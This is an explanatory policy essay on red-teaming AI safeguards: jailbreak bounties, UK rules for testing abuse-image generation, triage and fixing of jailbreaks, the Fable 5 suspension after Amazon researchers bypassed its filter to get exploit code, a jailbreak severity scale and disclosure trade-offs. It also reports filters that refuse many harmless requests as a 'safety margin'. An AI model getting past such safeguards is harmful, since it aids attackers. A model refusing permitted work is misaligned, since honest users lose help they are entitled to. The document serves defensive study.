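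Specialists choose the questions before the test and write down what a harmful answer would contain. They can choose questions whose answers they already know, so the test doesn't teach them anything new. A tester then looks for a prompt that makes the model answer. Experts cleared by the company or a government to see the material compare each answer with the description and record whether the safeguard passed or failed. Everyone else, including most of the company's staff, sees only these results.

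A successful tester may still learn something new from the answers. To prevent this, the company can run the tester's prompt itself and report only whether it worked. It could also use harmless stand-in questions that the safeguard treats like the dangerous ones. Stand-ins are safer for a large contest, but the company has to check that the safeguard treats both kinds alike.

OpenAI's biology bounty shows how such a test works in practice. The table gives the terms OpenAI announced for each round.

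| Round | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, on biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, with GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A set chosen in advance, number not announced | $50,000 |

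In the first three rounds, a tester had to find one prompt that made the model answer every question from a new chat with no earlier messages. This rule separates a reusable method from a long argument that happened to work once. Anyone at OpenAI can check the claim by pasting the prompt into a new chat and asking the questions. But malicious users can argue with a model for hours, and a test with this rule gives little evidence of how well the safeguards resist them.

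OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation. Moderation adds to the other safeguards because OpenAI can investigate or ban a user whose conversation is flagged. Being flagged would matter less to a malicious user who needs only one answer and doesn't mind losing the account. A prompt that produced all the answers before being flagged could therefore still reveal a weakness worth fixing, even though it wouldn't earn the full reward.

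In both 2025 rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts. The April 2026 terms list no such prize, only smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion. This is unfortunate, because the information is just as useful to a malicious user whether it took one prompt or several to get.

An NDA covers the prompts, the answers and the findings. OpenAI's announcements leave out the questions, who grades the answers and the grading standard. Publishing the questions would be unwise, but keeping them secret means outsiders can't judge whether they are good. Outsiders also can't easily compare the rounds, because the model, the number of questions and the subject have all changed.

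### What a fixed set can miss

A malicious user may ask about something that isn't in the set, because five or ten questions can't cover biology and experts tend to choose the dangers they already know about. The size of the set also affects what the result means.

If a jailbreak works on a share p of all dangerous questions and the company picks n of them at random, the chance that the jailbreak works on all n is pⁿ. When p is 80%, that chance is about 33% for five questions and about 11% for ten. Such a jailbreak would be extremely useful to a malicious user, yet it would usually fail to win the main prize in either version.

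Even if the jailbreak fails on every question, the company can't be sure it is useless. After ten failures, it could still work on about 26% of all questions, because a jailbreak with that success rate would fail ten times in a row 5% of the time. After five failures, the figure is about 45%. In practice the test questions aren't chosen at random, and a good expert can choose five that represent the subject better than a random sample would. Even so, the company should record how many questions each prompt worked on, not just whether it worked on all of them.

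After a few rounds, engineers may have adjusted the filter to block the particular questions in the set, so the safeguards will do better on the test than they would elsewhere. A second set that neither testers nor engineers have seen would show whether this has happened. The company can also replace a few questions in each round and keep the rest for comparison.

Neither change helps with dangers the experts never thought of. To find those, testers have to explore freely, which is when they are most likely to produce new dangerous knowledge. This work is best left to a few cleared specialists who already know most of what the model could tell them. A larger group can then test the safeguards with fixed questions, including new ones based on what the specialists found.

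### Hiring weapons specialists

A company that uses fixed questions about weapons needs people who can write the questions and recognise a correct answer. A grader with no training in chemistry might be alarmed by a confident but wrong answer and overlook a short, accurate instruction.

In March 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, with a salary between $245,000 and $285,000, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that the person would help train Claude and that OpenAI had a similar job. Anthropic later advertised for analysts to enforce its rules, including one for radiological and nuclear harms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*.

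The Next Web notes that critics call Anthropic a doomsayer. They might see such advertisements partly as publicity, since a company that needs a weapons expert must have a very powerful product. The high salaries show that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, but not how large the danger is. Estimating that requires knowing how much a model adds to what a person could learn from books, which the specialists can help measure.

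A more worrying objection is that the job itself could spread dangerous knowledge. To teach a filter what to block, a specialist may have to write down which materials and steps matter most. The company would then hold a short guide to the subject, possibly with weaker security than a government laboratory. The specialist may also teach colleagues more than they need to know. These risks are good reasons to control what specialists write and who reads it, but not to do without specialists, because the company would still have to decide what to block and would probably do it badly.

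Anthropic's work on nuclear weapons suggests a way for a company to test its AI without learning most of the secrets involved. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment. According to Anthropic, the agency then gave the company a selected list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine. Anthropic could use the list without learning all the information it was based on.

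Anthropic can't easily check whether the list leaves out something important, and the list reveals a little about what the agency considers sensitive. The arrangement also requires an expert government body willing to spend a year on one company's models. It suits nuclear weapons unusually well because governments already keep much of the knowledge secret. It is harder to use for biology because many of the relevant experts work in universities and publish their research.

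### Testing for child sexual abuse images

A chemist can test whether a model gives dangerous instructions without making a weapon, but testing whether a model produces child sexual abuse images may involve making one of those images. Making one is a crime in the UK even if it is AI-generated, and the Internet Watch Foundation explained in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (November 2025) that testers risked committing an offence if they did so by accident.

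The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes a similar problem with extreme pornography and with sexual images of people who have not consented. The law prevented companies from testing for this material or exposed them to serious legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods. For instance, a company can check whether a filter blocks a written request without letting the model generate an image, but this doesn't show what the model would generate if the filter failed.

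Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it does not protect a company that makes an illegal image during a test until ministers have written the regulations, Parliament has approved them, and the Secretary of State has authorised the particular tester.

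The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate these images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026, but the older laws against the images themselves still apply to testers. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the new offence is aimed at people who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

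AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. It planned to design the conditions with the Home Office, after consulting the industry, the police, child safety groups and academics. PublicTechnology (2025) reported that a group of experts is also meant to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers' wellbeing. People who check such images can suffer from seeing them.

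Under the Act, the regulations may let ministers suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge testers for the cost of the scheme. They may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. The UK government wanted this power in case an authorised tester seriously breached the safety rules. A criminal penalty is a stronger threat than an NDA, which normally leaves a company to sue for damages after a leak.

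In tests for child abuse images, the images may be more dangerous than the method that produced them. According to the UK government, offenders already adapt ordinary AI models to make abuse images and sell the results to one another. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. A leaked jailbreak might therefore give these offenders little they don't already have, but a leaked image could harm a real child whose likeness appears in it. Testers should make as few images as possible, record whether the safeguard held, and delete the images as soon as the rules allow.

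The scheme permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do could choose not to apply. Some campaigners argued in November 2025 that the government needed to do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Strict conditions could also put off small developers, whose models may have the weakest safeguards.

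### Programmes for verified defenders

Some people, such as programmers who find and repair flaws in hospital software, need a less restricted model for their ordinary work. Criminals often falsely claim to be testers in conversation, so developers have started to check such claims separately and relax some safeguards for people who pass.

OpenAI's trusted access for cyber work and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are two such programmes. OpenAI asks individuals to verify their identity, and businesses can apply on behalf of their staff. Anthropic chose a limited number of organisations to use Mythos Preview. An identity check lets in more defenders, including people who work alone, but it doesn't show why they want access. Choosing known organisations gives better evidence of purpose, though Anthropic then depends on each one to decide which employees and contractors get access.

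A dishonest user is easier to stop if they are verified than if they are anonymous, because the developer knows their name, can withdraw their access and can give the records to the police. But the developer may not notice the dishonesty in time, because an honest search for flaws looks much like a dishonest one until someone uses a flaw in an attack. Even after losing access, the user still knows about the flaws they found.

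The developer could catch such a person earlier by asking defenders to register the systems they are responsible for, and by questioning any work on other systems. This would suit a bank checking its own network, but it would work less well for open-source software, because anyone may legitimately search it for flaws, and a flaw there can affect thousands of companies.

Someone who steals a tester's account gets access without being vetted. Better vetting may make accounts more attractive to steal, since it makes access harder to get any other way. The criminal who broke into an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox was trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, so there is some demand for this access. A developer can require a physical security key at every login, limit how much each account can do in a day, and ask for a new identity check when the pattern of use changes.

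The risk of theft also grows with the number of accounts. If thieves stole one account in a thousand each year, a programme with 50 organisations of 20 users each would expect one theft a year, and a programme with 500 such organisations would expect ten. (These figures are also invented.) Keeping the programme small therefore reduces this risk, but it tends to favour large companies that already have good security teams. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software may need the help more, and they are harder to verify.

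## Grading and fixing what testers find

When a tester reports a jailbreak, company staff have to reproduce it to confirm the report, judge how serious it is, choose and test a fix, and find out whether anyone has already misused the weakness. How well they do this largely determines f, the share of the harm that a fix removes in the illustrative model.

### From report to repair

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one success is weak evidence that an attack works reliably. In its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. A handful of attempts can't establish that rate, because an attack that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts. Its chance of succeeding in at least 20 of 40 is less than 1%. Staff also need to use the same model, product and settings as the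 tester. Then a specialist has to check whether the answer is correct.

The quickest fix is often to change a filter, which doesn't require changing the model. Retraining the model may protect against more variants of the attack, but it takes longer and can change how the model handles unrelated requests. If the model is an agent, the company can also limit what a successful attack achieves. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft recommends restricting what agents can do and requiring human approval for sensitive tasks. OpenAI is developing filters that monitor a model's internal signals as it writes and can interrupt a harmful answer.

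Rerunning the tester's original prompt is the easiest test for a fix to pass, because a filter can learn to recognise that prompt and still miss the same request in other words. A better test uses variants written by someone who hasn't seen how the fix works, along with older attacks the company has saved, in case the fix has reopened an old weakness. The company also has to try many harmless requests, because a filter that refused everything would pass all the other tests.

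Finally, if the company has kept past conversations, staff can search them for the same method. Anthropic requires customer data for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to be kept for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this policy has real downsides with customers but lets the company study jailbreaks and limit their effects. Searching these records can't find misuse more than 30 days old, and it can't take back a harmful answer that a user has already received.

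### What makes a jailbreak serious

A jailbreak is more serious if it works on many harmful requests, if other people can easily repeat it, and if it gives an attacker real help that is hard to get elsewhere. The last factor matters most, because a prompt that reliably makes a model explain something anyone can find with a search engine saves a malicious user only a few minutes.

OpenAI applied this reasoning when it opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026. The company pays for reports of weaknesses that could cause material harm, such as an attack that makes an agent leak its user's data. It leaves jailbreaks out of the public programme and handles some in private campaigns, such as its biology bounty. It also excludes ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to use rude language or return information that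 is easy to find through a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for other flaws, case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and the company can take discrete steps to fix them.

These exclusions save staff from sorting through screenshots of a chatbot swearing, and they give people less reason to practise on trivial targets. But a new method that a tester discovers on a trivial request may also work on a serious one. A tester who has to demonstrate harm to get paid has a reason to keep going until the model produces something dangerous. OpenAI could reduce this incentive by accepting reports of promising methods and trying them on dangerous questions itself. The condition about discrete fixes also suits ordinary software bugs better than jailbreaks, which often have no discrete fix.

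### Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of staff working on its safeguards in the month before launch.

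Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, are part of many defenders' daily work but closely resemble attacks.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws.

Anthropic wants Fable 5's filters to block everything in the first two categories. It also lets them block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A jailbreak that only unblocks requests within the margin probably produces harmless answers.

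Before the launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at the time that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### Amazon's report and the export-control order

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. According to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the report described how the researchers had jailbroken the model and reached abilities that Axios's sources called a national security threat. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The complaint was unexpected from Amazon, a major investor in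 Anthropic. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks.

Nolan (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself, and that fears of cyberattacks and unauthorised Chinese access also influenced the government. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Jassy met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

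Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers worldwide. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

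### The dispute over the finding

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the researchers had found. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had got past a safeguard and that Fable 5 had then identified several software flaws. The model also wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. In its first statement, Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a bypass.

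Anthropic later tested this claim and reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the model had done what it was supposed to do. Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and have the analysis behind them re-examined. Although Anthropic chose to show her the report, she had at least read the evidence and was willing to judge it publicly under her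 own name.

The government never published a detailed case. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing the weakness or pausing access. An official said no other company's models counted as national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos. Officials therefore seem to have worried about what the underlying model could do if more safeguards failed, while Anthropic was judging what this jailbreak had produced.

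The officials' worry was reasonable, because a small failure matters more when the model behind the safeguard is dangerous. But a jailbreak that works on requests in the safety margin doesn't show that the same method would work on clearly dangerous ones. To justify withdrawing the model on these grounds, the government would have needed evidence that it did, and it has published none.

Anthropic's account also has a weakness. The company called the behaviour routine defensive work, but its own list of high-risk uses that Fable 5 should refuse includes writing exploits, and the model appears to have written one. If Haiku could write the same exploit, it was of little use to an attacker, but the filter still apparently missed something that Anthropic had designed it to stop.

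### The return with a new filter

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The export controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.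 If that account is accurate, the new filter may have done more to settle the dispute than to improve security.

A 99% block rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and Anthropic might notice someone making so many. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no figure for new variants of it.

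When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so an honest programmer still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report. The fix for this finding therefore took almost nothing away from malicious users and led to more refusals for honest ones.

### Anthropic's severity scale

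The dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software companies rate ordinary flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

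**Capability gain** is how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools. The top score of 4 is for help that matches experts' work or greatly speeds it up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if an expert has to pick a few good answers out of many bad ones. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A zero on this axis ends the assessment at CJS-0.

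**Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

**Ease of weaponisation** measures how much effort and how much skill with language models an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak can be easy to use even if its output would impress a hacking expert.

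**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. A technique gets zero if it took months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential.

Assessors add the four scores to get a level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores on such a scale works like adding logarithms, which multiplies the underlying numbers. A jailbreak that is ten times as useful and ten times as easy to obtain is roughly a hundred times as dangerous. Assessors can't lower the resulting level, but they can raise it, for example if the company has no quick fix or if the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

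### Grading a hypothetical finding

Suppose a vetted tester spends three months developing a prompt that makes a model write working exploits for one kind of office software. The tester reports it and tells nobody else.

| Axis | What the company establishes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No public model can write these exploits, and an expert would need several days for each | High |
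| Breadth | The prompt works on several flaws, but only in this kind of software | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It usually works on the first try, and the user needs no skill in prompting | High |
| Discoverability | It took three months to find, and only the tester and the company know it | Zero |

The total would probably put the finding near the middle of the scale. If someone then posted the prompt on a forum, discoverability would rise from zero to the maximum, and the level would probably rise too. If a free model could write the same exploits a year later, a new assessment would rate the finding CJS-0.

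A company could act too slowly on a finding because of its low score for discoverability. A finding is less dangerous while it is confidential, but that is also when the company has its best chance to fix it before anyone misuses it. If staff always worked through findings in order of severity, they might leave this one until it leaked or an attacker rediscovered it. They could avoid this by also grading each finding as if it were already public, and using the higher grade to set the deadline for a fix.

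### Who has taken up the scale

The closest thing to wider adoption came in November 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware described it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. Assessors score four factors from zero to three. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. A weakness scores zero for ease of discovery if finding it requires, for example, the kind of privileged account that a company might give a hired tester.

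The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised companies not to rely on the framework in the meantime. It also stressed that companies should still put a finding that scores zero through their normal procedures.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* described Anthropic's proposal as a welcome sign that AI developers had reached a conclusion that people who manage software flaws reached years ago. Anthropic's partners still have to agree on a definition of a universal jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Until they do, companies that say their testers found no universal jailbreaks may mean different things.

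A severity scale also does little good if findings don't reach the right people. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that current arrangements for reporting jailbreaks don't work. In the Fable 5 case, a dispute over one report reached the White House within a day. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it would create a team to monitor its main reporting channels day and night.

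A more basic problem is how to grade a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. If assessors count the other jailbroken models as tools already available to attackers, each company can give the finding a zero, and nobody has to fix it. The bug-bounty company 0DIN instead gives widespread weaknesses a higher grade. In its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on how many developers and models the jailbreak affects. Unlike Anthropic, however, 0DIN doesn't consider what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak. A company could use Anthropic's scale to estimate the harm from its own product and 0DIN's to decide whether to warn other developers.

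Anthropic also has a stake in how people grade jailbreaks. Its draft scale gives the most weight to capability gain, and it wrote the draft just after a dispute in which capability gain was its best argument. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would get CJS-0. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but a company that grades findings against its own products has a reason to grade them low. Disputed cases need an outside assessor with access to the evidence.

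### Whether fixes make models harder to break

Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, compared how long his team of experts took to find universal jailbreaks in two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

Davies calls expert time a rough measure. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the time spent inventing it. Two models are also too few to establish a trend. On the other hand, the team's methods became more sophisticated over its two years of this work. If the team was better at breaking models by the time it tested the second one, the comparison understates how much the safeguards had improved.

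Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment, such as separate filters and extra training, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. He compared results from a contest run with Gray Swan against the models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

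The Institute found even better evidence in a single model, where it took hours to unlock help with biological misuse but only minutes to unlock other harmful help. The model's intelligence can't explain the difference. Developers had put much more work into preventing biological misuse.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from hired attackers. The Institute found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reported them and worked with the companies to fix them, so testing was part of the investment. But the companies were building new filters at the same time. A developer could separate the two effects by training one copy of a filter with testers' findings and another without, then having a new team attack both in private. If the first copy took much longer to break, the findings would have been worth paying for.

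### What remains unfixed

The Institute's experts still broke the better-protected model, and protection varies widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models using the same attacks under the same conditions. The researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. This fits Davies's argument about investment, but the result for the strongest models applies only to the attacks the researchers tried. AI Frontiers reports that somebody has since used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

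Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures for the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards on chemical weapons. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and 69% against the second. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so developers also need to notice and stop people who keep trying.

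Models' vulnerability to prompt injection varies even more. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even the lower rate could matter for an agent that reads thousands of emails and web pages from strangers.

### What a fix costs honest users

Developers can make almost any safeguard look stronger by having the model refuse more requests. To measure both harmful answers and needless refusals, *FORTRESS* (2025) paired 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with harmless versions of the same requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a low average risk score of 14.09 out of 100 but refused the harmless versions most often. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on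 both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

A small increase in the refusal rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. In an invented example, a coding assistant receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. Its developer widens the filter so that it catches 99% of the malicious requests instead of 95%, but it also refuses 2% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. The change stops four more malicious requests and refuses about 10,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,500 for each malicious request it stops. That could be worthwhile if the four requests would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if a free model would have answered them anyway.

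Refusals can also make other systems less safe. Moussouris argues that software flaws remain even when a model's safeguards make them harder to find, and that strict safeguards hold back defenders while their adversaries keep working. Her argument is strongest for work that Anthropic classes as high-risk, such as penetration testing and bug-bounty work. Fable 5's filters are supposed to refuse this work until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate, so much of the burden falls on people who find software flaws for a living.

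Defenders can judge whether a fix is worthwhile only if developers publish both the share of attacks it blocks and how many more harmless requests it refuses. Anthropic published the first figure for Fable 5's new filter but not the second.

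## Deciding who may see, publish and reuse the attacks

A fix may only partly stop an attack, and may protect only one company's models, so a written finding can stay dangerous long after the company has dealt with it. The company has to decide who may read the finding. It can keep it secret permanently, share it with other AI companies, publish a description without the working prompts, or publish everything. Sharing more helps more defenders and lets more people check the company's claims, but it also gives malicious users more information they can use in attacks.

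### Permanent secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the results of their biology bounties secret. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA, and the permanent programme it announced in July 2026 also requires one. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Participants may say that the programme exists and they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal almost anything else, including jailbreaks it has already fixed.

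For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic (2026) had a much more open policy, which it replaced with a bug bounty in May. The table compares the three sets of terms.

| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Anthropic's software policy, until May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers must keep secret | Prompts, answers, findings and communications | Jailbreaks, the test questions, details of filters and models, other participants' names | The flaw, until Anthropic gives written notice |
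| Publishing a finding | Under the NDA | Only with permission | Anthropic supports it, once both sides agree on timing |
| Warning other companies | Under the NDA | Only with permission | Anthropic encourages it |
| What the company may do with a report | Not announced | Use, share or publish it indefinitely | Use it, and share details, to deal with flaws |

Anthropic has good reasons to be stricter about jailbreaks than about software flaws. It can usually repair a software flaw completely, and a flaw in its website won't help anyone make a biological weapon. The rule on warning other companies is harder to defend. If a participant finds that a jailbreak of Claude also works on Gemini, Anthropic's published terms forbid telling Google without permission. In its software policy, Anthropic promised never to restrict reports of that kind.

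An NDA mainly reduces careless leaks. Testers who have signed one know not to post a screenshot or use an attack prompt in a conference talk, and the company can sue if they do. The rule against naming other participants also makes it harder for criminals to find people worth bribing. But an NDA does little to stop a dishonest tester from selling a finding anonymously, and nothing to stop someone else from stealing it.

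The same contract can also keep an unfixed weakness secret. Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak in January, and the company decides not to block it because it thinks doing so would mean refusing too many honest requests. In June the tester tries the prompt on the company's new model, and it still works. The company may have made the right choice, but the contract bars the tester from telling customers, regulators or other researchers about the jailbreak, so they can't judge that choice.

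Anthropic's right to publish adds to the imbalance. The company could describe a test that went well, while a participant who knew of one that went badly couldn't reply. Anthropic has also published bad news, including the universal jailbreak in its public demonstration. But it chose to do so, and outsiders can't know what else it might have published.

A company could keep most of the benefit of an NDA while letting testers report an unfixed weakness to a government body such as AISI and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. After a set period, it could also let them say publicly that a serious weakness remains, without saying how to exploit it. This would alert malicious users to the weakness, but it would help them far less than publishing the attack prompt.

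### Sharing among companies

A company that never discloses an attack protects only its own customers at most. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that one flaw could recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. Unrelated models can share weaknesses too. If the first company to learn of an attack tells the others privately, they can all work on a fix, and malicious users learn nothing from the disclosure unless someone leaks it.

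The illustrative model left out other companies. Suppose a weakness affects five companies equally, each company's fix removes 80% of the harm on its own models, and each person who sees the finding has a 0.5% chance of leaking it. (These figures are also invented.) As before, malicious users have a 30% chance of finding the common weakness on their own and a 2% chance of finding the rare one. The table gives the total expected harm across the five companies. A value of 1 is the harm at one company if a malicious user knows about the weakness and nobody has fixed it.

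| Who sees the finding | Chance of a leak | Harm from the common weakness | Harm from the rare weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because nobody tests | None | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 people at one company, which fixes only its own models | 5% | 1.40 | 0.29 |
| 30 people at five companies, which all fix their models | 14% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100 people at five companies, which all fix their models | 39% | 0.58 | 0.41 |

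For the common weakness, sharing is much better than secrecy, even if 100 people see the finding. For the rare weakness, telling 30 people is better than keeping the finding inside one company, but telling 100 is worse. With all three kinds of testing, the total harm is greater than if nobody had found the rare weakness. Even if all five companies fix it, testing reduces the total harm only if no more than about 16 people see the finding, or roughly three at each company.

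Companies can limit how many people see an attack by sending it to named engineers instead of a shared inbox. The company that has the attack could also withhold the prompt, offer to run it on another company's model, and report only whether it worked. The second company would then know whether it had a problem before anyone there had seen the attack. A common severity scale, like the one Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 dispute, would help companies agree on which findings to pass on.

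Private sharing still leaves out the public. Academics can't check whether the companies fixed anything, and small developers may not belong to the sharing group even though their models have the same weakness. If a finding would embarrass every member, they all have a reason to keep quiet about it.

### Publishing after a deadline

Software researchers often give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it, usually 90 days according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). The deadline stops a company from ignoring a report forever. Arora and colleagues found that publishing software flaws speeds up fixes but also brings more attacks.

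This arrangement works best when the company can finish the repair before the deadline. After 90 days, an AI developer may have a filter that stops nearly all copies of a jailbreak but an unknown share of its variants. A researcher who then publishes the prompt gives malicious users a good starting point for new variants.

The deadline is also hard to apply when the researcher doesn't know at the start which companies are affected. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak to one company on 1 March and discovers in late May that it works on another company's model. If the researcher still publishes on 30 May, the second company will have had only a few days to respond. If every newly affected company gets another 90 days, publication could be postponed repeatedly.

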